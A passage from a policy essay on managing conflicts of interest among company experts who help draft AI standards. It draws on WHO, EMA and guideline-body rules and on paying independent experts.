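Industry's main objection to strict rules is that they drive away expertise. Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports a warning from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, that strict interpretations of the European Medicines Agency's rules could worsen staffing problems as research becomes more specialised. EFPIA's members have an obvious interest in who assesses their medicines, but the concern is reasonable. It may apply even more strongly to AI, because few people outside the leading developers have trained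 a frontier model.

The WHO, the UN's health agency, separates giving evidence from making decisions. It normally excludes company employees from work on its guidelines, but makes an exception if their information or opinions are essential. All interested companies must then have an equal chance to contribute. Their staff may work only on the parts where they are indispensable, and may never attend the meetings that decide the recommendations. The WHO must also report their participation.

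Under such a rule, the eight employees could explain to the AI group what a test involves, and the others would then write the clause without them. The *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* excludes members with significant conflicts slightly later in the process. They join the whole discussion of the evidence as external advisers, but take no part in discussing or voting on the final recommendations.

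The drafters might still write a requirement that nobody can carry out, so they could ask company experts to check the text for such mistakes. The Canadian task force that issued the *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* has specialist advisers who review key documents, including the final guideline, but do not provide input into the recommendations or vote on them. An AI group could publish the companies' comments and its replies so outsiders could see whether a change fixed an error or merely saved money.

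Companies might also withhold facts that would support a stricter clause. On the scientific panel, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request information from a model provider, if at least a third of the panel supports this. The AI Office must first decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It then shares the information only with the members working on the task, through a secure system. CEN and CENELEC have no comparable power, so an independent drafting group would need the Commission's help or the developers' goodwill to get such information.

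Former company employees can supply some of the missing knowledge. The panel's ban covers only current jobs and contracts, so a researcher who left a developer last month could apply after declaring the job and any large shareholding. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced 60 members with experience in fields including frontier AI, technical auditing and industry, which is good evidence that independent specialists exist. But drafting a standard can take years of meetings, and fewer people may be willing to do that than to advise, as the panel does.

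Paying independent members would help. The Commission pays panel members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests. Its 2016 rules also allow payments of up to €450 a day to independent individuals in expert groups, but only in exceptional cases. If the AI group needed 40 days' work a year, paying the two academics without grants and the two civil society members that rate would cost €72,000 a year. The money should not come from a single developer, since that would create the dependence the payments are meant to avoid. A public grant or a levy on all participating companies would be safer. Few AI specialists would leave a developer for €450 a day, but the payments could allow a charity to send the same person to every meeting.
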